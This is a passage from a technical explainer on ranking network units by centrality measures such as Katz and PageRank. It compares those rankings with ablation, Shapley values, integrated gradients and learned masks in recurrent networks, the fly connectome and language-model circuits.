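A unit's effect on one output is the sum of many positive and negative paths, and is roughly normally distributed around zero. About 8% of units have less than a tenth of the typical effect, and about 5% have more than twice the typical effect. The scores can't identify either group, because they differ by 2.4% and for reasons unrelated to the signs of these paths. They are less misleading about effects on the whole network, because units in a random network have roughly equal effects on it.

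Bartolucci, Caravelli and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging locality of network influence*, found similar behaviour in many graphs without negative weights. Let A be the table of weights after any discounting, and let rᵢ be the sum of node i's row. They approximate the node's score by

1 + rᵢ / (1 − q),

where q is an average of the row sums over the whole network and is the same for every node. For Katz centrality, this puts the nodes in exactly the same order as their strengths. The approximation works when the largest eigenvalue is well separated from the others, which usually requires a graph that isn't too sparse.

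They tested it by repeatedly swapping the targets of two links in random 100-node networks. Each swap changes the paths but leaves every node with the same number of incoming and outgoing links. The Katz scores hardly changed on average, and the fluctuations became negligible once about 30% of all possible links were present.

The approximation also worked well for the Katz scores of 4,039 Facebook users and the PageRank of 9,914 web pages. But the web test used a damping factor of 0.3 instead of the usual 0.85. With that setting, the random walker restarted on 70% of its steps, so long paths could hardly have mattered.

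### How trained weights differ

Training makes weights depend on one another, so a trained network may not have these problems. Suppose training adds 0.06 to every weight among a group of 50 units in the random network of 1,000. The addition alone has an eigenvalue of 50 × 0.06 = 3. Tao proves that if an added structure of this kind has an eigenvalue above 1, the combined network has an eigenvalue close to it.

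In the matching eigenvector, the entries for the group's 50 units are typically about 13 times as large as those for the other units. In the leading eigenvector of the absolute weights, the group's scores are less than 8% higher than the rest. The structure that training adds can therefore be obvious in the signed weights but faint in the absolute ones. This network is unstable, but dividing every weight by 4 would make it stable without changing either ranking.

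Missing connections or a few very large weights would also make the absolute matrix less uniform. *Finite rank perturbation of non-Hermitian random matrices* (2024) extends the results on separate eigenvalues to sparse random networks whose added structure has only a limited number of nonzero weights.

Some separate eigenvalues are uninformative. In many models of brains, each neuron's outgoing weights tend to be either all positive or all negative. Tao shows that this can produce a few separate eigenvalues whose positions vary from one random network to the next, so a ranking by their eigenvectors would partly reflect chance. These eigenvalues disappear if the excitation and inhibition arriving at each neuron balance exactly.

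This problem is easy to detect in a trained network. If the network's PageRank or eigenvector scores on absolute weights correlate almost perfectly with in-strength, the longer paths add almost nothing to the ranking.

### Effects that depend on the current state

Real units don't stay linear, which usually stops runaway growth. Many recurrent networks use the function tanh, which squashes large positive or negative inputs towards 1 or −1. A unit close to either limit is saturated, and passes on little of any further change in its input. If both units in the first loop pass on half of a small change, the loop gain falls from 0.81 to 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20, and the amplification from 5.26 to 1.25, even though the weights haven't changed.

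A ReLU can break a loop completely by switching off. Suppose X and Y are ReLU units that inhibit each other with weights of −0.9, and both receive an input of 1. Each settles at 0.53. If X's input rises by 0.1, X rises by 0.53, because it inhibits Y more and Y then inhibits it less. But if X's input rises by 0.2, Y switches off and X rises by only 0.67, while the linear calculation gives 1.05.

How much X depends on Y also changes. At the start, removing Y would raise X from 0.53 to 1, but once Y is off, removing it has no effect. A fixed graph is therefore a linear approximation that holds near one state, and another state may need different edges and a different ranking.

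The Jacobian is the table of effects near a given state. It shows how much a small change in each unit alters every other unit at the next step. In a brain it has to be measured, but in a network with known weights it can be calculated by multiplying each weight by the slope of the receiving unit's activation function at its current total input.

Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose a way to do this in the fruit fly. They would stimulate chosen neurons with randomly varying light and record how other neurons respond. Because the brain doesn't control the light, an unobserved input shared by two neurons can't be mistaken for an effect of one on the other.

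Pospisil and colleagues have so far tested this only in simulations. In a linear simulation of 121,327 neurons, using the connectome as a starting guess reduced the error at least tenfold. In simulations with more realistic, nonlinear neurons, the estimates approached the Jacobian for the neurons' current voltages. The researchers therefore expect the effectome, their name for the full table of effects, to vary with the brain's state.

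### Unrolling the network in time

Making a separate copy of every unit for each time step removes the loops. If X sends to Y, then the copy of X at each step sends to the copy of Y at the next. Every edge points forward in time, so the graph is a feedforward network, and each copy can have its own activation and slope. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every unit at every step.

This also shows when a unit matters. In the loop with weights of 0.9 and −0.9, suppose a constant input to X begins at step 1. Over the first seven steps, X is 1, 1, 0.19, 0.19, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.31. Without Y, it would stay at 1. Removing Y makes no difference at step 2, raises X by 0.81 at step 3, and raises it by 0.15 at step 5. X eventually settles at 0.55, but that value doesn't show how Y's effect changes from step to step.

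The unrolled graph is large. A fully connected network of 1,000 units, unrolled for 100 steps, has 100,000 copies of units and about 100 million edges between them, although the computer has to store the weights only once. The analyst must also decide how many steps back to go. An effect takes 44 steps to fall below 1% of its original size if the leading eigenvalue is 0.9, and 459 steps if it is 0.99.

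Adding up the scores of a unit's copies doesn't give the right score for the unit. In the earlier example, a unit u sends to itself with weight 0.5. Multiplying each copy's activation by its gradient gives contributions of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which add up to 4, but removing u lowers the target by only 2. The sum is too large because the earlier copies of u affect the target partly through the later ones.

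Counting only the paths that don't return to u fixes this in a linear network. With nonlinear units, the result is still an approximation, because removing u may switch other units on or off.

### Firing rates in simulated spiking networks

The best result for Katz centrality in networks with feedback comes from simulated neurons that add up their inputs, gradually leak the total away, and fire when it reaches a threshold. In *From Structure to Activity*, Mc Kay Fletcher and Wennekers (2018) compared how often each neuron fired with several centralities, including in-degree, eigenvector centrality, PageRank, NeuronRank and Katz centrality. Katz centrality predicted firing rate best, with an almost perfect correlation in every kind of network they studied.

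In a thesis that summarises the study, Betteti lists six kinds of network. The connections were either random or small-world, and each pattern was used for one excitatory network and two networks with inhibition, one of which required all of a neuron's outgoing connections to have the same sign. Most of the other centralities correlated with firing rate only in the simplest case, the random excitatory network.

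Mc Kay Fletcher and Wennekers suggest that Katz centrality does well because it captures disinhibition, the excitation of a neuron through two inhibitory links in a row. Any sum over signed paths does this. The result also fits Sharkey's interpretation of the receiving score as the settled activity of a linear network. Surprisingly, spiking neurons were close enough to linear for Katz centrality to work so well.

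But a neuron's firing rate measures what it receives, and the rest of the network may not depend on a neuron that fires a lot. In Sharkey's example, a sink has a receiving score of 13.3, almost as high as the 14.5 of the second node in the loop. Removing the loop node lowers total activity by 63.7, while removing the sink lowers it by 13.3, all of which is the sink's own activity.

A unit can also contribute a lot to the output while its activity barely fluctuates. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* describes one such unit in a recurrent network that predicts a chaotic series of numbers. The experimenters measured the unit's contribution by removing many different combinations of units. A method that predicts activity perfectly would have ranked this unit too low.

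### Pruning echo state networks

*Downstream network transformations* used an echo state network, a recurrent network with random internal connections in which training changes only the weights from the internal units to the output. These networks are a natural test for rankings on loops. Their designers usually keep the spectral radius below 1 so that the effects of old inputs die out.

*Centrality-Based Pruning for Efficient Echo State Networks* tests five scores on networks of 200 to 700 units. Three are in-strength, out-strength and their sum. The other two measure the balance between positive and negative weights, one for incoming connections and the other for connections in both directions. All five scores use only a unit's direct connections, so the study does not test PageRank or Katz centrality.

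The procedure removes low-scoring units and retrains the output weights. These are the largest improvements for the two tasks:

| | Chaotic series | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Balance in both directions | Out-strength |
| Units before and after | 200 and 182 | 500 and 463 |
| Error before and after | 0.01048 and 0.00929 | 0.406 and 0.225 |
| Reduction in error | 11.3% | 44.6% |

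The study compares the pruned networks only with unpruned ones, not with networks that had units removed at random. This matters most for electricity demand, where the error before pruning rose from 0.245 with 200 units to 0.406 with 500 and 0.635 with 700. The larger networks may have been fitting noise in the training data, so removing almost any units might have helped.

In one case, removing a single unit out of 200 reduced the error by 35.6%. That unit may have been unusually harmful, or the error may be very sensitive to small changes in the network. If the error is that sensitive, trying many network sizes and reporting the best one would produce an apparent improvement even with a useless ranking.

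The balance scores are also an odd basis for removing unimportant units, because they are lowest for units whose connections are mostly inhibitory, however strong those connections are. The study presents their success as evidence that signs matter. That is plausible, but removing strongly inhibitory units is a different test from removing units with little effect.

### Small circuits in the fly brain

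Pospisil and colleagues' results on the fly connectome are more encouraging for eigenvectors. They weighted each connection by its number of synapses, took the sign from the sending neuron's predicted neurotransmitter, and left out connections with fewer than five synapses. They calculated the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues because these patterns of activity should last longest and have the largest total effects if all neurons receive similar random input.

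To measure how concentrated each pattern is, they counted the neurons needed to account for 75% of its sum of squared entries:

| Eigenvectors | Neurons needed, on average |
|---|---|
| Top 10 | About 50 |
| 10th to 100th | About 500 |
| 100th to 1,000th | About 1,500 |

Fifty neurons are about 0.04% of those in the analysis. In a dense network with independent Gaussian weights, a real eigenvector would need about 27% of the units to reach the same 75%. The fly's leading eigenvectors therefore identify much smaller groups than the dense calculation would suggest, and experimenters could study these groups separately.

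This is consistent with the dense calculation, because the fly brain is very sparse. Only about 0.01% of neuron pairs are connected, so a neuron has about a dozen inputs on average. In a random network this sparse, in-strengths would differ by about 36% instead of 2.4%. Taking absolute values would multiply the spectral radius by about 3, compared with nearly 280 in a dense network with as many neurons as the fly brain. Pospisil and colleagues also kept the signs of the weights. Their result supports using signed eigenvectors in sparse networks, but it provides little evidence about absolute weights in a recurrent network where every unit connects to every other.

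Even in the fly, the first eigenvector doesn't rank the whole brain, because it is concentrated in a small visual circuit and gives almost all other neurons a score near zero. The eigenvalues also decline slowly, and the 1,000th is still about a tenth of the largest. Bates and colleagues used a different connectome and treated all weights as positive, but this slow decline may help explain why they couldn't approximate their influence scores for the fly with 1,000 eigenvectors.

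The first eigenvector, whose eigenvalue is the largest in magnitude, also shows the limits of the linear model. Its main neurons all inhibit one another or are inhibited by others in the group. Its eigenvalue is negative, so in the linear model their activity flips sign at every step. Real neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and when Pospisil and colleagues set negative activity to zero, the neurons switched off quickly after becoming active together.

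The circuit may still do something useful. In simulations of motion on one side of the fly, two of the circuit's neurons stayed active, but with motion on both sides, the other neurons suppressed these two. Researchers had already proposed that this circuit compares motion across the two eyes, so the eigenvector led to a plausible circuit without using that knowledge. The 45th eigenvector led to a group of neurons that inhibit each other. In simulation, the neuron with the strongest input silenced the rest.

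Nobody has yet tested these predictions by perturbing neurons in a living fly. Pospisil and colleagues also predict that the circuits work largely independently, so stimulating one has little effect on neurons outside it. If they are right, removing the neurons with the highest scores on the first eigenvector would do little to the rest of the brain.

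## How rankings compare with removing units directly

Ablation has been the main test of the rankings so far, but removing a unit can greatly worsen the network's performance for uninteresting reasons, or do no harm because another unit compensates. Other ways of measuring dependence avoid some of these problems, and they are also alternatives to graph-based rankings.

### How ablation can mislead

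Suppose a unit outputs 5 on every input, and later layers need that constant. Setting the unit to zero could ruin the network's output, but replacing its activation with the average, or with its activation on another input, would change nothing. Both results are correct, because the network needs the 5 but the unit carries no information about the input.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces called subcomponents. In one test, the model had to close an angle bracket and gave the right token a probability of 54.7%. Three subcomponents carried the relevant output of the last attention layer. Removing two of them lowered the probability only to 49.8%, but removing the third essentially destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think the third subcomponent mainly sets the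 usual size of later activations. Zero ablation would rank it near the top, although it probably has little to do with brackets.

Redundancy has the opposite effect and makes useful units look useless when they are removed one at a time. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage. Removing all six changed the model's output probabilities by a median KL divergence of 4.99, on a scale where zero means no change. Removing six random neurons usually gave a value close to zero.

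In the reverse test, they kept the six neurons, along with four that rank highly on many unrelated prompts, and zeroed the other roughly 86,000 feedforward neurons in the same six layers. The median divergence was only 0.053. So the six neurons account for nearly all of those layers' contribution here, yet ablating neurons one at a time would rank them near the bottom.

Biologists have the same difficulty. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005) notes that most studies disable one gene or neuron at a time and often see little effect. In genetics, possible reasons include duplicate genes and alternative pathways.

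A later unit can also compensate when an earlier one is removed. Suppose an input of 1 feeds two ReLU units, e and f, with weight 1 each. Unit e inhibits f with weight −2, and the output is e + f. Normally e is 1 and f is 0, so e supplies the whole output. Removing e raises f to 1, so the output is still 1. *The Hydra Effect* reports similar behaviour in language models, where removing one attention layer caused another layer to compensate.

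### Removing parts of a game-playing network

Fakhar and Hilgetag studied these interactions in a network small enough to test thoroughly. It played the arcade game Space Invaders, with 12 inputs that summarised the screen and six outputs, one for each action. An evolutionary algorithm chose its connections and their weights. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a typical person.

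The first experiment removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time. Among the neurons, removing either of two input neurons did the most harm, while removing output neuron 0 made almost no difference. But the most harmful connection to cut was the one from neuron 0 to itself. Cutting it alone did more damage than removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including that one.

Activity in neuron 0 makes the agent do nothing. An input called −4 excites the neuron, and its connection to itself inhibits it. If that self-connection is cut, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the agent freezes. Removing the whole neuron prevents this, as does also cutting the connection from input −4. Neuroscientists call it a Sprague effect when a second lesion restores a behaviour that the first one disrupted.

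Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed many different combinations of parts and averaged the effects. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons. Input −4 got a negative score, meaning it harmed performance on average. Single removals had instead suggested that two other neurons were harmful.

Whether the results of single removals are biased, as Fakhar and Hilgetag say, depends on the question. The intact network can do without neuron 0, so the neuron's high average must come from cases in which other neurons are already missing. The inhibitory connection doesn't fully explain the neuron's rank, because removing the neuron also removes the risk of freezing. But single removals did not reveal the harmful effect of input −4, which matters to anyone who wants to understand or repair the network.

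### The Shapley value

Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a game theory measure designed to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. If units are added one at a time, starting from none, each one changes performance by some amount when it joins. A unit's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

Suppose a network has two units, and scores 10 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. Whichever unit joins first adds 10, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 5. Here is the same calculation for two other networks:

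| | Loss without one unit | Loss without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Each adds 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The network needs both | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The Shapley values always add up to the total performance, so redundant units share the credit instead of getting none. But the values are the same in all three networks, so one still has to remove the units separately and together to find out whether they are interchangeable, independent or both necessary.

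A ranking by Shapley value can also place the members of an essential group low. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives the example of an orchestra, where each string player has a fairly small value because the others can cover for them, although the section's values may add up to a lot. The paper also points out that the value is a single number for the whole performance, so it doesn't show when a player contributes.

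Computing Shapley values exactly is impractical for all but small networks, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders of removing the units, which takes about 1,000 tests per unit. In Kramár and colleagues' example, where ablating every neuron node once would take a month, sampling 1,000 orders would take about 86 years.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient attribution takes much less compute than removing units one at a time, because one backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every unit. Multiplying the slope by a unit's activation estimates the effect of zero ablation, and multiplying it by the difference in the unit's activation between two prompts estimates the effect of swapping in the other prompt's activation. Unlike a graph of weights, gradient attribution accounts for biases, attention and which units are on. But in the example of e and f, it attributes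 the whole output to e, although removing e has no effect.

The slope can be misleading if a unit is saturated. Suppose the output is 1 − m, where m is a ReLU unit with a bias of 1 that receives x with weight −1. If x is 2, m is off and the output is 1. A small change in x has no effect, so the slope is zero and x gets no credit. But setting x to zero turns m on and lowers the output from 1 to 0.

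Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the slope at several points between the replacement value and the actual one. As x rises from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change in x gives the correct answer, 1. With ten points, the method needs ten backward passes per prompt.

However, integrated gradients change all the inputs together, so they don't always match the effect of removing one. In the earlier network with inputs s, r and w, the output is 4. These are the scores if all three inputs start at zero:

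| | s | r | w | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output after removal | 2 | −8 | 2 | −4 |
| Gradient × activation | 10 | −8 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | −8 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 6 | −4 | 2 | 4 |

Scores that add up to the output can still give wrong predictions about the effect of a change. A 2024 theorem, discussed in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), shows that methods like integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to small changes in its input.

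Gradient-based rankings often identify the right neurons. Shilov and colleagues scored each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the top answer's log-probability. On arithmetic prompts, the 40 neurons with the highest average scores included between 60.7% and 93.3% of the neurons that other researchers had linked to arithmetic in the same model. These percentages don't show how many of the 40 neurons are relevant. The reference list also isn't a complete record of ablations, because the other researchers chose neurons partly by their output weights.

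Shilov and colleagues then built a graph from neurons' scores instead of weights. They linked neurons that scored highly on the same prompts more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then searched for tightly connected groups. This search found the six neurons for "an", which removing neurons one at a time would have missed. The groups had to pass removal and retention tests on new prompts, and on 10.3% of these prompts a group accounted for the contribution of at least one layer. Most predictions may depend on larger sets of neurons, or on groups that the search didn't find.

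### Learned masks

A learned mask assigns each component of a model a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the component works normally, and at 0 its activation comes from a contrasting prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers at once to preserve the right answer, usually with a penalty for leaving many components on. Because other components are partly off during training, the mask can reflect how components work in combination. However, training can be unstable, and each penalty setting produces a circuit of only one size.

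Arora and colleagues avoid the penalty by learning a score for each component. At each training step, they pick a random number k and set each component's dial to

1 / (1 + e^−(s + c)),

where s is the component's score and c is the number that makes the dials add up to k. If two components have scores of 1 and −1 and k is 1, then c is 0 and the dials are 0.73 and 0.27. Since k keeps changing, the same scores have to work for circuits of every size. The result is a single ranking in which each smaller circuit fits inside the larger ones, like Russian dolls.

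This is closely related to integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of ordinary gradient descent gives, on average, a weighted version of integrated gradients. Later steps adjust the scores using networks already partly switched off according to the current ranking.

### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Nikankin and colleagues also used, covers 12 combinations of tasks and models. Each method being tested ranks a model's attention heads and feedforward layers, or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on as a circuit, and replaces the activations of the rest with those from a contrasting prompt. It then measures how strongly the circuit favors the right answer, relative to the whole model, and averages over circuit sizes. A random ranking scores about 0.25.

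In September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the official leaderboard with 5.6 for ranking connections, well ahead of the runner-up's 1.95. Arora and colleagues also report these averages for ranking whole components on the validation data:

| | Passes per task | Preference for the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference in activation | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
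| Learned mask with a penalty | 3,000 | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Replacing one component at a time | 63,000–144,000 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The accuracy column uses a measure that Arora and colleagues added. It counts how often the circuit favors the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits.

Replacing one component at a time is the most direct measurement and takes by far the most computation, but it produced a worse ranking than integrated gradients. It tests each component with the others intact, whereas the benchmark replaces many at once. Arora and colleagues also tried the reverse, restoring one component at a time in a run on the contrasting prompt. This scored 0.28, little better than chance, as expected if an answer needs several components together.

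The simple gradient did badly too, although it correctly combines signed paths when the same units stay on. It may fail because a slope can't reliably predict the effect of a change as large as replacing a whole feedforward layer. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with their own method mainly about feedforward layers, not attention heads. When they ranked individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B instead, the simple gradient's accuracy score averaged 0.48, compared with 0.60 for integrated gradients and 0.02 for a random ranking.

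The large lead on the leaderboard is hard to interpret because a circuit can score above 1 by exaggerating the model's behaviour. In the network with inputs s, r and w, removing only r gives an output of 12, three times that of the whole network. A method that maximises the score should therefore rank r last, even though removing r changes the output more than removing s or w.

Matryoshka Attribution loses its lead on accuracy. For connections, it averaged 0.83 on the validation data, while a less compute-intensive variant of integrated gradients averaged 0.94. Choosing small values of k more often during training raised Matryoshka Attribution's average to 0.92. So learned masks are clearly better at finding parts that push the model towards the right answer, but gradients are about as good at finding small circuits that produce that answer.

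Arora and colleagues did not include a PageRank-style score in these comparisons, and none of the ranking experiments covered so far tested PageRank against integrated gradients or learned masks on a shared benchmark. Ameisen and colleagues came closest with their ablation checks, but compared influence only with direct edges and activations. It is therefore unclear whether a PageRank-style ranking would score closer to 0.25 or to 2.

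The benchmark would make this easy to test. Gradient methods already score every connection between components. One could normalise the absolute scores, run reversed PageRank from the output, and evaluate the ranking like the others. Comparing it with a ranking based only on weights would show how much the prompts contribute.

### Small circuits that fail under attack

A circuit can reproduce a prediction without containing everything the prediction depends on. In the earlier example of cancelling paths, the output is 3·h1 − 3·h2 + h3, and all three hidden units are 1. Keeping only h3 gives the right output of 1, because turning off both h1 and h2 removes two terms that cancel. But if only h1 is off, the output is −2. Only a circuit with all three units gives the right output whatever happens to the units outside it.

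Bushnaq and colleagues ran this kind of test on their small language model, which has 67 million parameters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. They found a circuit of six subcomponents that raises this probability to 89.5% when everything else is off. They then used an optimiser to choose which excluded subcomponents to switch partly back on to do the most damage, and the probability fell below 0.05%.

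When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a circuit that could withstand such attacks, they needed 150 subcomponents, 25 times as many as the six in the small circuit. They explain that the six are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress other pathways that would predict different words. Even the larger circuit wasn't complete, since an attack lowered its probability for "her" to 44.3%. For the bracket prompt, the small circuit had 14 subcomponents and the robust one had 158, about 11 times as many.

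On the bracket prompt, the effect of a removal also depended heavily on which other subcomponents were on. In the complete model, removing the output of the second attention layer lowered the probability of the bracket from 54.7% to 1.5%. In the robust circuit with everything else off, removing the same subcomponents left the probability at about 100%.

These results weaken any claim that a ranking is right because its top units can reproduce an answer. They also apply to most learned masks, which aren't trained against an attacker. But the attacks may exaggerate how many units matter, because an optimiser can create combinations of activity that never occur in normal use. The robust circuits are better evidence of what the model needs under any interference than of what it needs on ordinary text.

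### When the task changes

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested whether the same parts of a model have the same effects in different tasks. Their prompts listed the links between three points, A, B and C. One task was to check for a path from A to C through B, and the other for a direct link from A to C. Only the instruction differed between the two tasks.

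Researchers altered the output of selected attention heads in five models and measured the effect on later parts of each model. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on a later head was 0.0107 in the path task and 0.0238 in the direct-link task. Its influence on another head changed from −0.0145 to 0.001. The weights were the same in both tasks, so a ranking computed from a graph of the weights would give each head the same score in both.

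Mohapatra and Bassett made Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B switch between two similar tasks by editing their early activations while keeping the prompt the same. For each prompt, they estimated how a change in one head affects a later head, both before and after the edit. They used these estimates to predict the effect of a separate intervention. Using the estimate for the current task instead of the average of the two reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma, but only by 5.0% in Qwen. A fixed edge weight can at best be a compromise between tasks, and the resulting loss of accuracy seems to vary widely between models.

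The evidence that influences change is stronger than the evidence that the order of important units changes. Mohapatra and Bassett followed only three heads and one later point in each model. When they replaced the activation of each with its average, the later point had by far the largest effect on the answer in both tasks. Among the heads, the pattern of importance changed more than the pattern of influence in two models and less in the other two.

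Rankings can also carry over between related tasks. Arora and colleagues used the ranking from one task in Llama-3.1-8B to choose circuits for another. This worked well for some pairs of tasks, and the same two attention heads ranked highly for subtraction, addition and calculating with months. A ranking computed from fixed weights might find such shared units, but it can't show which task needs them.
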